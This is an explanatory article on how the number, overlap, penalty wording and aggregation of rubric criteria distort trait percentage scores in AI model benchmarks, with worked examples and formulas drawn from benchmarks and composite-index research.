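# How the number, overlap and applicability of sub-criteria distort trait percentage scores

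## How a list of criteria becomes a trait percentage

A trait percentage is a score for one general quality, or trait, of an AI model's behaviour, such as honesty, care for the user or skill in moral reasoning. There is no single correct response to compare with, so evaluators write a list of criteria, each describing one thing a good response does. They check a response against each criterion and report the share of the available points that it earns.

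Each statement on the list is a criterion, which a judge marks as met or not met for a given response. The rubric is the full list of criteria with their weights. The judge can be a person, but in most of the benchmarks discussed here it is a language model that reads the prompt, the response and the criteria. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics back to educational measurement. They expect a rubric to break down into independent units, and they call a criterion atomic when it is a minimal yes-or-no proposition.

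A concern is a single thing that a rubric's author cares about, and it may appear on the list as one criterion or several. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how language models handle information-seeking questions, has one criterion for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The criterion lists five patterns that count against a response, including hollow flattery and uncritical acceptance of a dubious premise. Another author could have written five criteria for the same concern.

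### From verdicts to a percentage

Scoring starts with a prompt, the message that the model receives. The model writes a response, and the judge returns a verdict on each criterion. The evaluator multiplies each verdict by the weight of its criterion, adds up the results, and divides by the total that a perfect response would earn:

$$T = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

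Here *T* is the trait percentage, *k* is the number of criteria for the trait, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the verdict on it, 1 for met and 0 for not met. The sum in the denominator is the points available, including the weights of criteria that the response failed. When all weights are equal, the formula reduces to the number of criteria met divided by *k*.

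*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula, without the factor of 100, to reward a model during training. The paper divides by the sum of the weights to keep rewards comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weighting. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to grade AI agents that write research reports, with 4,014 criteria across 203 tasks, an average of 19.8 per task.

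Weights record someone's judgement of how important each criterion is, and the scale differs between projects. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number between −10 and 10. Gunjal and colleagues converted labels into fixed weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. An essential criterion therefore counts just over three times as much as an optional one, while in *PRBench* one criterion can count up to ten times as much as another.

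A benchmark has many prompts, so the evaluator must also decide how to combine their scores. Wang and colleagues compute a score for each task and then average the scores, which gives every task the same influence however many criteria it has. Pooling all the criteria into one count can give a very different figure. For example, suppose one prompt has two honesty criteria and another has eight, all of equal weight. A model that meets two criteria on each prompt scores 100% on the first and 25% on the second, an average of 62.5%. If the criteria are pooled, the same model has met four out of ten, or 40%.

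The verdicts contain errors. Wang and colleagues compared eleven configurations of language-model judges with 402 verdicts that human experts had settled on, and the best configuration agreed with the experts about 84% of the time. A judge's mistakes can therefore distort a percentage, as can a badly composed list of criteria. To separate these two problems, it helps to start with an imaginary judge that makes no mistakes.

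### Two models and four concerns

Suppose a user asks an AI system for its opinion of a business plan that gives the wrong market size. An evaluator wants to score the response for honesty. She has four concerns that matter equally to her, so she writes one criterion for each and gives each a weight of 1.

| Concern | Criterion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The response says how certain its assessment is | not met | met |
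| 2 | The response makes no false statement of fact | met | met |
| 3 | The response corrects the wrong market figure | met | not met |
| 4 | The response names the plan's main weakness | met | not met |
| Trait percentage | | 75% | 50% |

Model A points out the wrong figure and the weak point, but in a tone of complete certainty. Model B hedges its assessment carefully and says nothing false, but it mentions neither problem. Model A earns three points out of four, and Model B earns two. The example assumes that the four concerns matter equally, and each has exactly one criterion, so 75% and 50% are the scores the evaluator intended. Scores from any rewritten version of her list can be compared with these.

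### Criteria with negative points

Many rubrics also contain penalty criteria, which carry negative points for unwanted behaviour. Akyürek and colleagues give the example "The response discusses IRC Section 355", a provision of the US tax code, for a prompt to which that section is irrelevant. The verdicts on such criteria are easy to get backwards, since "met" means that the response has the fault. In an example from the judge's instructions in *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of rubrics, an assistant correctly tells a user that smoking is bad, so the right verdict on the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information" is "not met".

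*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how AI agents revise research reports, gives the usual reason for leaving penalties out of the denominator. A response can at best lose no points on a penalty criterion, so the highest attainable score comes from the positive criteria alone.

HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that Arora and colleagues published in 2025, uses such a denominator, and several later benchmarks have adopted its rule. Each criterion, written by a physician, carries between −10 and 10 points, never zero. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the official protocol, the score for conversation *i* is

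$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{j} w_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

where *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of points for criterion *j* in that conversation and *v<sub>ij</sub>* is the verdict. The upper sum runs over all criteria, penalties included, and the lower one only over those with positive points. Let *m* be the mean of these scores over all conversations. The overall score, as a percentage, is

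$$S = 100 \times \min(1, \max(0, m))$$

The minimum and maximum clip the mean, replacing a value below 0 with 0 and a value above 1 with 1. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) state the same rule in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of part of HealthBench. Akyürek and colleagues include only the lower limit, which gives the same result because no conversation can score above 1.

The rule clips only the mean, not the individual conversation scores, and this affects the result. Suppose a conversation offers 20 positive points, and the response earns 5 of them but incurs a penalty of 8. It scores (5 − 8)/20, or −0.15. If a second conversation scores 0.75, the mean is 0.30. If the evaluator had clipped each conversation's score before averaging, the mean would have been 0.375, and the penalty would have lowered it by less. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models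 across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) clips the score for each quality dimension of each response. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, sets no floor, on the grounds that a wrong answer that also contains fabrications is worse than an unhelpful one.

Penalties can also change a percentage when the responses stay the same. Suppose the evaluator of the business plan rewrites criterion 4 as a penalty: "The response leaves out the plan's main weakness", at −1 point. The positive points available drop from four to three. Model A still meets criteria 2 and 3 and avoids the penalty, so it earns two points out of three, or 67%. Model B meets criteria 1 and 2 but incurs the penalty, so it earns one point out of three, or 33%. Both scores fall, and the gap between them grows from 25 to 33 percentage points.

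Akyürek and colleagues warn of this effect and propose min-normalised scoring, which subtracts the lowest possible total from both the points earned and the points available. In the example the lowest possible total is −1, so Model A gets (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) and Model B gets (1 + 1)/(3 + 1), which restores the original 75% and 50%. This works exactly whenever the penalty simply negates the positive criterion and has the same weight. Akyürek and colleagues use this score for their results by category, where HealthBench's rule can fail because some prompts have only penalty criteria in a category, leaving no positive points to divide by. Gunjal and colleagues avoid the difficulty by wording criteria about faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a good response earns points for meeting them.

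### Percentages in current use

*MoReBench* (2025) applies this kind of scoring to moral reasoning. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas and assigned each criterion to one of five dimensions. For each dimension, the benchmark reports the proportion of criteria that a model satisfies in its thinking trace, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. A trace satisfies a penalty criterion if it does not contain the unwanted behaviour. The table shows the results for two 2025 models and the number of criteria in each dimension, calculated from the dimension's share of the total.

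| Dimension in *MoReBench* | Share of criteria | Average per dilemma | GPT-5-high | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 38.6% | 8.9 | 55.9% | 69.0% |
| Logical process | 24.2% | 5.6 | 51.5% | 64.7% |
| Helpful outcome | 16.1% | 3.7 | 67.6% | 63.1% |
| Clear process | 13.1% | 3.0 | 59.6% | 71.0% |
| Harmless outcome | 7.9% | 1.8 | 84.6% | 84.2% |

On an average dilemma, the harmlessness figure is based on about two criteria and the identification figure on about nine. The published results use 500 of the dilemmas. If that half has the same mix of criteria as the whole set, each model's harmlessness percentage summarises about 900 verdicts and its identification percentage about 4,400. With that many verdicts, one odd criterion will not shift either percentage much. Comparing the dimensions is harder, because each percentage depends on how demanding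 the experts made the criteria. A blank response would satisfy every penalty criterion, so if the penalties cluster under harmlessness, as the dimension's name suggests, a model could earn part of the 84% by writing nothing.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the low figures. When models wrote their own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, the best models included 89% of the considerations in the human-written rubrics. Some of these models are newer than those in the table, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that leaves a consideration out of its reasoning may well be able to name it when asked to list what matters.

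HealthBench assigns each criterion to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Hisada and colleagues report scores on every axis for 18 models over 79 consultations. The number of criteria per axis ranges from 41 for instruction following to 442 for completeness. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the highest scorer overall, scored 0.639 on completeness and 0.754 on instruction following. Because there are only 41 instruction-following criteria, at least 38 of the 79 consultations contribute nothing to the instruction-following score.

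### What comes from the model and what from the list

When one model scores 75% and another 50%, both scores depend partly on the list of criteria, although a reader will attribute the difference to the models. The makeup of that list often has mundane causes. *MoReBench* told its experts to write at least 20 criteria per dilemma, and they wrote 23 on average. Identification received nearly five times as many criteria as harmlessness. The experts may have thought it deserved that much more of the score, or a dilemma may simply contain more things to identify than ways to do harm, but the percentages are the same in either case.

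Even when a score changes because the model changed, the trait itself may not have changed. *MoReBench* notes that wordier models tend to score higher on benchmarks of this type because a longer text has more chances to meet a criterion, and it adds a second score that corrects for length. HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, also adjusts for response length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

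A trait percentage can change because of the model or because of the list. Apart from the wording of penalties, three features of a list can change the percentage even when every response stays the same. Splitting one concern into several criteria, each with the full weight of the original, raises that concern's share of the points. Overlapping criteria credit or penalise the same behaviour more than once, which is why Akyürek and colleagues told their experts to avoid repetition. Conditional criteria, which apply only when the prompt or response meets some condition, change the number of points the evaluator divides by. They make up 36 of the 129 criteria in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets.

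## What splitting a concern does to the score

Suppose the evaluator of the business plan finds her first criterion, "The response says how certain its assessment is", too coarse. She replaces it with four:

- The response says how confident it is in its overall verdict
- The response marks which of its figures are estimates
- The response says what information it lacks
- The response says what could change its assessment

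Each new criterion has a weight of 1, the same as the old one, so this is a weight-adding split. The list grows from four criteria to seven. Model A, which sounds certain throughout, fails all four new criteria, so its score drops from three out of four (75%) to three out of seven (42.9%). Model B, which hedges carefully, meets all four, so its score rises from two out of four (50%) to five out of seven (71.4%). Model A goes from leading by 25 percentage points to trailing by nearly 29, although neither response has changed.

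### The size of the change

Let *N* be the number of equally weighted criteria on the original list and *S* the score on that list, written as a fraction. Let *v* be the verdict on the criterion that the evaluator splits, 1 for met and 0 for not met, and let *k* now stand for the number of parts. If every part receives the same verdict as the original, the split adds *k* − 1 copies of that verdict to the list. The new score is

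$$S' = \frac{NS + (k-1)v}{N + k - 1}$$

Subtracting the old score gives the change:

$$S' - S = \frac{(k-1)(v - S)}{N + k - 1}$$

Splitting a criterion therefore raises the score if the response met that criterion and lowers it if it did not. For Model A the change is 3 × (0 − 0.75)/7, or −32.1 percentage points, and for Model B it is 3 × (1 − 0.5)/7, or +21.4. Because the change depends on *v* − *S*, a high-scoring model loses more when a criterion it fails is split than it gains when a criterion it meets is split. At a score of 75%, the loss is three times the gain.

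Splitting one of *N* equally weighted concerns into *k* criteria raises its share of the available points from 1/*N* to *k*/(*N* + *k* − 1). With four concerns, splitting one into four criteria raises its share from 25% to 57.1% and lowers each of the others from 25% to 14.3%, although the evaluator didn't change them. The same split has less effect on a longer list. With 20 concerns, it raises the share from 5% to 17.4% and changes the score by at most 13 percentage points.

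Statisticians who build country rankings know this effect well. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that weighting variables equally gives more weight to dimensions that contain more variables. It adds that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, even if it is unintentional.

Several questions about one concern can easily get the same answer, as an example from a real list shows. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models follow instructions by breaking each instruction into yes-or-no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and then a two-sentence summary. Three of its eight questions concern the summary: whether there is one, whether it has two sentences, and whether it captures the main points. A response with ten perfect reviews and no summary gets three noes and scores 5/8, or 62.5%. With a single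 question about the summary, the same response would score 5/6, or 83.3%.

The formula also covers unequal weights if *N* is the total weight of the list divided by the weight of the split criterion. Penalties behave differently under HealthBench's rule because the denominator excludes them, so splitting a penalty does not increase the denominator. Suppose a response earns 15 of 20 positive points and incurs a penalty of 4, for a score of 55%. If the penalty is split into three, each deducting 4 points, and the response incurs all of them, the score falls to 15%. Akyürek and colleagues note that adding negative criteria mechanically lowers raw averages. Their min-normalised score still drops, but by less, falling from 62.5% to 46.9% in this example.

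### When the parts receive different verdicts

The four criteria about certainty need not stand or fall together. A response can mark its estimates and still never say what would change its mind. If it meets *m* of the *k* parts, the change in the score becomes

$$S' - S = \frac{(k-1)(v - S) + (m - kv)}{N + k - 1}$$

The term (*k* − 1)(*v* − *S*) is the effect of weight alone, as before. The term *m* − *kv* is the points the parts earn minus the points they would have earned if each had repeated the original verdict. It is zero when all the parts agree with that verdict.

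If each model meets two of the four new criteria, Model A scores 5/7 (71.4%) and Model B scores 3/7 (42.9%), the opposite of the result at the start. The added weight lowers A's numerator by 2.25 points, but the two parts A meets add back 2. The added weight raises B's numerator by 1.5 points, but B loses 2 because it no longer gets full credit for the concern.

A weight-adding split can therefore change the score because the concern now counts for more, because the judge has looked at it more closely, or both. The closer look may well be an improvement, but a reader cannot tell from the new percentage alone how much of the change it explains. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, isolates the effect of the closer look with a weight-preserving split, which divides the original points equally among the parts.

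### When two models swap places

The order of two models often matters more than either percentage. If every part repeats the original verdict, the gap between models A and B after the split is

$$S'_A - S'_B = \frac{N(S_A - S_B) + (k-1)(v_A - v_B)}{N + k - 1}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the models swap places exactly when the numerator changes sign. The numerator's first term, *N*(*S<sub>A</sub>* − *S<sub>B</sub>*), is A's lead measured in criteria. If both models get the same verdict on the split criterion, the second term is zero and the order cannot change. If A fails the criterion and B meets it, each additional part reduces A's lead by one criterion.

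In the example, A leads B by three criteria to two. Splitting concern 1 into two criteria produces a tie, and splitting it into three puts B ahead.

| Parts of concern 1 | Share of the points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 71.4% |

On a list of 20 criteria, a lead of 10 percentage points is only two criteria, so splitting one criterion into four can reverse it.

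The same condition applies to averages when one list serves many prompts, except that the verdict on the split criterion is replaced by a pass rate, the share of prompts on which a model meets it. Suppose a list has ten criteria and A leads by 3 percentage points on average, while B passes one criterion 15 points more often. A's lead adds up to 30 points across the ten criteria, and splitting that one criterion subtracts 15 points for each extra part. A and B therefore tie when it is split into three parts, and B leads when it is split into four.

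The same distortion can occur without splitting a criterion, when a list's author writes more criteria for a minor concern than for a major one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. One response correctly answers Paris. The other gives a wrong answer but has a heading and a friendly closing, so with equal weights it scores higher, because it meets two criteria for presentation and the correct response meets one for correctness. The example is deliberately extreme, but the arithmetic is the same as when a single presentation criterion is split in two.

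If A does at least as well as B on every criterion, splitting a criterion cannot put B ahead, because every criterion adds zero or more to A's lead, whatever its weight. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove more generally that, in rankings based on weighted sums, the order of two alternatives stays the same under every choice of weights if, and only if, one of them is at least as high on every dimension. For the "only if" half, the proof puts all the weight on a single dimension, so B wins if it is better on that dimension. Splitting approaches the same extreme, since a criterion cut into enough parts ends up with nearly all the points.

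This immunity depends on the verdicts on the new criteria as well as the old ones. If two models both fail a coarse criterion, only one of them may meet some of its parts. The other can then fall behind on the new list, even if it was never behind on the original one.

Most comparisons between models are not immune, so it helps to know how fragile they are. Foster and colleagues measure this by mixing the original weights with any other set of weights and finding the largest proportion of the mixture, *ε*, that the new weights can make up without reversing the order. If *G* is the leader's margin and *C* is the largest margin by which the other model wins on any one criterion, the limit works out as

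$$\varepsilon^{*} = \frac{G}{G + C}$$

In the business-plan example, *G* is 0.25 and *C* is 1, so the limit is 0.2. A weight-adding split into *k* parts is equivalent to a mixture with *ε* = (*k* − 1)/(*N* + *k* − 1). For the split that produced the tie, *k* = 2 and *N* = 4, so *ε* is also 0.2. An evaluator who has the verdicts on each criterion can therefore calculate, without rewriting any criteria, how much splitting it would take to change a ranking.

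Foster and colleagues apply the method to the Human Development Index, which then weighted health, education and standard of living equally. A significant proportion of the country comparisons stayed the same under every choice of weights, but many of those among the top ten countries had limited robustness. The order of close scores at the top of a model ranking may likewise depend on the weights.

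### Long lists and short lists

The number of criteria also affects how much each response counts towards the overall score. If the evaluator pools the criteria from all responses, a prompt with eight criteria has four times the influence of a prompt with two. A model that meets both criteria on the short list and four of the eight on the long one scores 60% when the criteria are pooled, but 75% when the evaluator averages the two percentages.

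The direction of the difference depends on where the model does well. If *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of criteria for prompt *i* and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score on that prompt, then

$$\text{pooled score} - \text{average score} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_i, s_i)}{\bar{n}}$$

where Cov is the covariance across prompts and *n̄* is the mean number of criteria. Pooling lowers the result for a model that does worse on prompts with long lists, and raises it for one that does better on them.

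*InFoBench* (Qin et al.) pools its score by dividing the number of requirements met across all instructions by the total number of requirements. Its 252 easy instructions have 690 requirements, and its 248 hard ones have 1,560, so the hard instructions make up just under half of the set but account for 69% of the score. A model that met 90% of the requirements on every easy instruction and 80% on every hard one would score 83.1% pooled, or 85.0% if each instruction counted equally. The difference is small, but it could reverse the ranking of two models with different strengths.

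Wang and colleagues used the other method for *LIFESEARCH*, averaging the scores of its 203 tasks. In a task whose weights add up to *W*, a criterion of weight *w* makes up *w*/(203 × *W*) of the final score. Dividing by *W* makes every task count equally, however many criteria it has and however high annotators set their weights, which range from 0 to 1. A task whose criteria all have weight 0.2 counts as much as one whose criteria all have weight 1.

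Giving each task equal weight in the average limits the harm that one badly split criterion can do. However many parts an author splits it into, it can affect only its own task's score, which contributes at most 1/203 of the total, or about half a percentage point. A pooled score has no such limit. Equal weighting still doesn't correct for splits within a task. If the authors split the same kind of concern finely in every task, each task score shifts in the same direction, and so does the average.

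*DRACO*, a benchmark for research agents, has unequal numbers of criteria across both tasks and categories. Each task has between 16 and 77 criteria, according to *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026). Of the 3,934 criteria in total, 2,048 concern factual accuracy and 475 concern citations. If all the criteria were pooled with equal weights, the task with the most criteria would count almost five times as much as the task with the fewest. Averaging the task scores instead would make the tasks count equally, but accuracy would still have more than four times as many criteria as citations. *DRACO*'s criteria have unequal weights, so the counts alone do not determine how much each category affects the score.

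*ResearchRubrics* (2025), another benchmark for research agents, averages by task even when it breaks down failures by category. For each task, it computes each category's share of the failed criteria, then averages that share over the tasks in which the category occurs. This keeps a few tasks with many criteria from dominating the breakdown. Within a task, though, a category with eight of the ten criteria will still account for 80% of the failures if the model fails every category at the same rate.

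*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) measures how much the averaging method can affect trait scores. It scores eight models on ten human values, such as power and benevolence, by the probability the models assign to responses that express each value. Some scenarios contain several responses linked to the same value, so a flat average over responses gives those scenarios more weight. The main analysis instead averages within each scenario first, partly because responses to the same scenario are not independent observations.

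The two methods ranked the ten values similarly, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.92 across models and ranged from 0.79 to 1.00. A correlation of 0.79 is about what results when two values four places apart swap places. The paper's main conclusion held under both methods, although some of the correlations supporting it moved by as much as 0.31. These scores are probabilities rather than verdicts on criteria, so the figures do not transfer directly to rubrics, but they do show that a model's profile can change while its behaviour stays fixed.

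Averaging has its own drawback, which is that it gives more weight to criteria on shorter lists. In the example with two and eight criteria, each criterion on the short list is worth 25 percentage points of the final score, and each one on the long list is worth 6.25, so a wrong verdict on the short list changes the final score four times as much. Pooling is better for measuring what share of all requirements a model meets, and averaging is better for measuring how well it handles a typical prompt.

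### When the extra weight is deserved

The evaluator might defend her longer list by arguing that being open about uncertainty has four sides. A response that neglects all of them has failed in four ways, she could say, so it should lose more than a response that omits one weakness of the plan.

This is a good argument if she thinks openness about uncertainty deserves 57% of the honesty score. In that case the original list was wrong to give it only 25%. Leaving a concern whole sets its weight just as splitting it does. But she began with four concerns that mattered equally to her, and if they still do, the longer list gives this one too much weight.

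Budget allocation, a procedure described in the OECD handbook, can settle the question. Experts distribute a fixed number of points according to importance. An author could distribute 100 points over her concerns before she counts the criteria, and then compare each concern's points with its share of the list. The handbook recommends the procedure for at most 10 to 12 items because more than that strains the experts, so it suits concerns better than individual criteria.

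Even when two criteria nearly always receive the same verdict, someone still has to judge whether they measure the same thing. The handbook gives the example of two indicators of business readiness for the internet: the percentage of firms that use it and the percentage that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88 in 2003, yet they may measure different things that each deserve full weight.

The origin of the criteria often helps show whether the extra weight on a concern is justified. In *InFoBench*, the number of requirements largely follows the instruction, so if a user makes three demands about a summary, the summary's extra weight has some basis. But length, content and position are easy to specify for a summary, and the user may list all three without caring about it three times as much as about anything else.

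The case is weaker when the number of parts was chosen for another reason. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that writes rubrics. They suggest breaking a broad quality such as coherence into several criteria, for instance whether a text has a premise, a development and a continuation. Telling good responses apart is a sensible reason to write more criteria, but the number written for that purpose does not reflect how much coherence matters. The model must also give each criterion a weight, so it could lower the weights of the parts to compensate, if it keeps track of their total.

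A quota can have a similar effect. Experts who must write at least 20 criteria per dilemma, as in *MoReBench*, may reach that number by splitting the concerns that are easiest to split. Factual content splits into many checkable items, while a quality such as tact may yield only one or two.

Weights on individual criteria do not solve the problem by themselves. An annotator for *LIFESEARCH* might reasonably give 0.5 to each of four related criteria without noticing that together they count twice as much as one criterion with the maximum weight of 1. In experiments, people tended to give the parts of a criterion more total weight than they would give the whole. *MBABench-2.0* avoids this between categories by fixing each category's weight in advance, so extra criteria split that weight instead of adding to it.

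## What overlapping criteria do to the score

Overlap can also arise by accident, for example when two experts working on the same rubric write the same requirement in different words. Suppose the business-plan list already has "The response corrects the wrong market figure", and a colleague adds "The response replaces the plan's incorrect market size with the right one". Any response that meets one of these criteria also meets the other, so the effect is the same as splitting the original criterion in two. Model A rises from 75% to 80%, and Model B falls from 50% to 40%.

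Criteria 3 and 4 on the original list overlap more loosely. Correcting the figure and naming the main weakness both tend to depend on how closely the model reads the plan, so the two verdicts usually agree. But each helps the user in a different way.

Duplicates are criteria that mean the same thing. Correlated criteria mean different things but tend to receive the same verdict. Suppose the evaluator collects 100 responses to the business plan and gets these verdicts on criteria 3 and 4:

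| | Names the weakness | Doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the figure | 40 | 10 |
| Doesn't correct it | 10 | 40 |

The verdicts agree on 80 responses and have a correlation of 0.6. If the evaluator takes this as duplication and deletes criterion 4, ten responses that missed the main weakness will score as well on this part of the list as the 40 that did both things. If she keeps both criteria but halves their weights, Models A and B tie at 66.7%, and A loses the lead she originally gave it for helping the user in two ways that mattered to her.

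Two criteria are duplicates if nobody can describe a response that meets one and fails the other. Any disagreement between their verdicts is then a mistake by the judge. If somebody can describe such a response, a disagreement gives information about the response being judged. Many pairs overlap only partly. For example, "The response gives the correct market size and cites a source" partly repeats criterion 3 but also requires a source. Rewriting it as "The response cites a source for the market size" removes most of the repetition and keeps the new requirement.

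Overlap between a positive criterion and a penalty is easier to miss because the two have opposite signs. Suppose the evaluator keeps criterion 3 and adds a penalty of −1 for "The response accepts the wrong market figure". Under HealthBench's rule, the denominator stays at four. Model A still scores 75%, but Model B drops from 50% to 25% because it loses a second point for the same omission.

### Nominal and effective weight

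The OECD handbook calls the basic problem double counting. When several indicators measure the same dimension, their weights add up to that dimension's nominal weight, which is its share of the points on paper. Overlap also has a second effect that this sum does not capture.

A nominal weight determines how many points a response can gain from a criterion. It doesn't determine how much the criterion contributes to the differences between responses. If every response meets a criterion, that criterion cannot separate any two of them, however many points it carries. Let *Y* = Σ*w<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>* be the points a response earns. The effective weight of criterion *j* is

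$$e_j = \frac{w_j \operatorname{Cov}(v_j, Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The variance in the denominator measures how widely the totals spread across responses, and the covariance measures how closely the verdict rises and falls with the total. The effective weights of all the criteria add up to 1. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) traces the measure to psychometric work by Stanley and Wang in 1968 and 1970.

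Take six criteria with equal weights, whose verdicts all have the same variance, σ². Three are exact duplicates and always receive the same verdict, *X*. The other three receive verdicts *Z*<sub>1</sub>, *Z*<sub>2</sub> and *Z*<sub>3</sub>, which are independent of *X* and of each other. The total is 3*X* + *Z*<sub>1</sub> + *Z*<sub>2</sub> + *Z*<sub>3</sub>, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = 9\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^2 = 12\sigma^2$$

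Each duplicate has a covariance of 3σ² with the total, so its effective weight is 3/12, or 25%. Each independent criterion has a covariance of σ² with the total, so its effective weight is 1/12, or 8.3%. The three duplicates together have 50% of the nominal weight but account for 75% of the variance.

Duplicate criteria have extra influence because a response meets either all of them or none. A response will often meet only one or two of three independent criteria, while three duplicates add either three points or none. Duplicates also spread the scores more widely. If responses meet each criterion half the time, six independent criteria give percentages with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If three of the six duplicate one another, the standard deviation is about 29 points.

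Partly correlated criteria have a similar effect. If the verdicts on the three grouped criteria correlate with one another at 0.5 instead of 1, the group still accounts for two-thirds of the variance. An effective weight well above the nominal one is therefore a reason to reread the criteria, but it cannot show whether they are duplicates.

Effective weights differ from nominal ones even when no criteria overlap. For uncorrelated criteria, the effective weight is proportional to the squared nominal weight times the variance of the verdict. A criterion weighted 10 can therefore contribute 100 times as much variance to the score as one weighted 1. The variance of a verdict is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of responses that meet the criterion. It is largest when half of them do, and falls to less than a fifth of that maximum when 95% do.

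An effective weight can also be negative. Suppose a rubric has two criteria for detail, whose verdicts correlate at 0.5, and one for brevity, which correlates at −0.6 with each of them. With equal weights and variances, each detail criterion has an effective weight of 56% and brevity has −12.5%. Brevity earns points, but brief responses tend to score lower overall because they lose more on detail. Paruolo and colleagues object that a share of the variance cannot sensibly be negative. They propose another measure, the main effect, defined as the fraction by which the variance would fall on average if one variable were held fixed.

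Estimating a main effect generally means fitting a curve to the data, but for a verdict that is either 0 or 1, the main effect is the squared correlation between the verdict and the total. In the example with six criteria, each of the three duplicates has a main effect of 75%, because fixing one fixes all three, and each of the three independent criteria has a main effect of 8.3%. These figures add up to 250%, so main effects cannot divide up a total as effective weights can. They are better suited to comparing criteria with each other.

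Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dean who rates staff on three equally weighted indicators: publications, teaching, and office hours with administrative work. Even after she standardises the indicators to the same variance, a correlation of 0.7 between the last two gives each of them a main effect of 0.66, against 0.23 for publications. By this measure teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, while by effective weight the ratio is about 1.7 to 1 (39% to 23%). Teaching and administration are plainly different duties, so the two indicators are correlated without measuring the same thing.

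Published rankings show the same kind of mismatch. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, a survey of recruiters had a nominal weight of 10% and the ratio of teachers to students had 20%. In a linear fit, the survey's main effect was 0.45 and the ratio's was 0.19, so the survey had more influence despite having half the nominal weight.

Compilers cannot always give each indicator its intended influence by adjusting the weights. Paruolo and colleagues show that, if the relationships are linear, exactly one set of weights achieves a given target, but some of those weights may be negative. For most of the indices they examined, no set of non-negative weights gave the indicators their stated importance.

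Adjusting a rubric's nominal weights to reach chosen effective weights is a doubtful goal, because effective weights depend on the responses as well as the list of criteria. If the next generation of models always corrects the market figure, the effective weight of that criterion falls to zero, although the evaluator cares about it as much as before. When criteria are merely correlated, nominal weights better reflect what she values, and effective weights help explain why some responses score higher than others. Duplicate criteria make the nominal weights themselves wrong, so she has good reason to change them.

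### One share for each group

The simplest correction is to put duplicates into groups, give each group one share of the weight, and divide it equally within the group. If there are *G* groups and criterion *j* belongs to a group of *n* criteria, its weight is

$$w_j = \frac{1}{G\,n}$$

Suppose a list has four equally weighted criteria. Three ask in different words for a correction of the market figure, and the fourth asks for the plan's main weakness. The three duplicates have 75% of the points, so a response that only corrects the figure scores 75%. Weighting the two requirements equally lowers that score to 50%, because each duplicate then has one-sixth of the points and the fourth criterion has half. If the two requirements are independent and equally hard to meet, the duplicates' share of the score variance falls from 90% to 50%.

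The shares can be unequal. An author who has split 100 points among her concerns can divide each concern's points among its criteria. Either way, adding another duplicate no longer changes the score if the judge gives it the same verdict as the others.

The correction depends on a sharp boundary between groups, so a small disagreement over wording can change the score a lot. If someone judges one of the three duplicates different enough to stand alone, there are three groups instead of two. That criterion's weight doubles from one-sixth to one-third, and the weight of the unrelated fourth criterion falls from one-half to one-third. The boundary can also be hard to draw, because criterion 1 may resemble criterion 2, and criterion 2 may resemble criterion 3, while 1 and 3 have little in common.

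### Clone-robust weights

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, look for weights that change gradually as items become more alike. Their main application is a benchmark with many tasks, some of them similar, but the mathematics applies equally to criteria. They represent each item as a point in a space where distance measures dissimilarity, so near-copies, or clones, lie close together. A weighting function gives each point in any finite set a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

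They want such a function to satisfy five axioms:

- **Positivity.** Every item gets some weight, so adding an item never silences another completely.
- **Symmetry.** If items can trade places without changing any of the distances, they get equal weights. Items that are all equally far apart therefore share the weight equally.
- **Fairness among near-copies.** Two items that are almost the same get almost the same weight, whatever else is on the list.
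- **Continuity.** If every item moves slightly, as when an author lightly rewords her criteria, every weight changes only slightly.
- **Locality.** Adding a near-copy leaves the weights of distant items almost unchanged.

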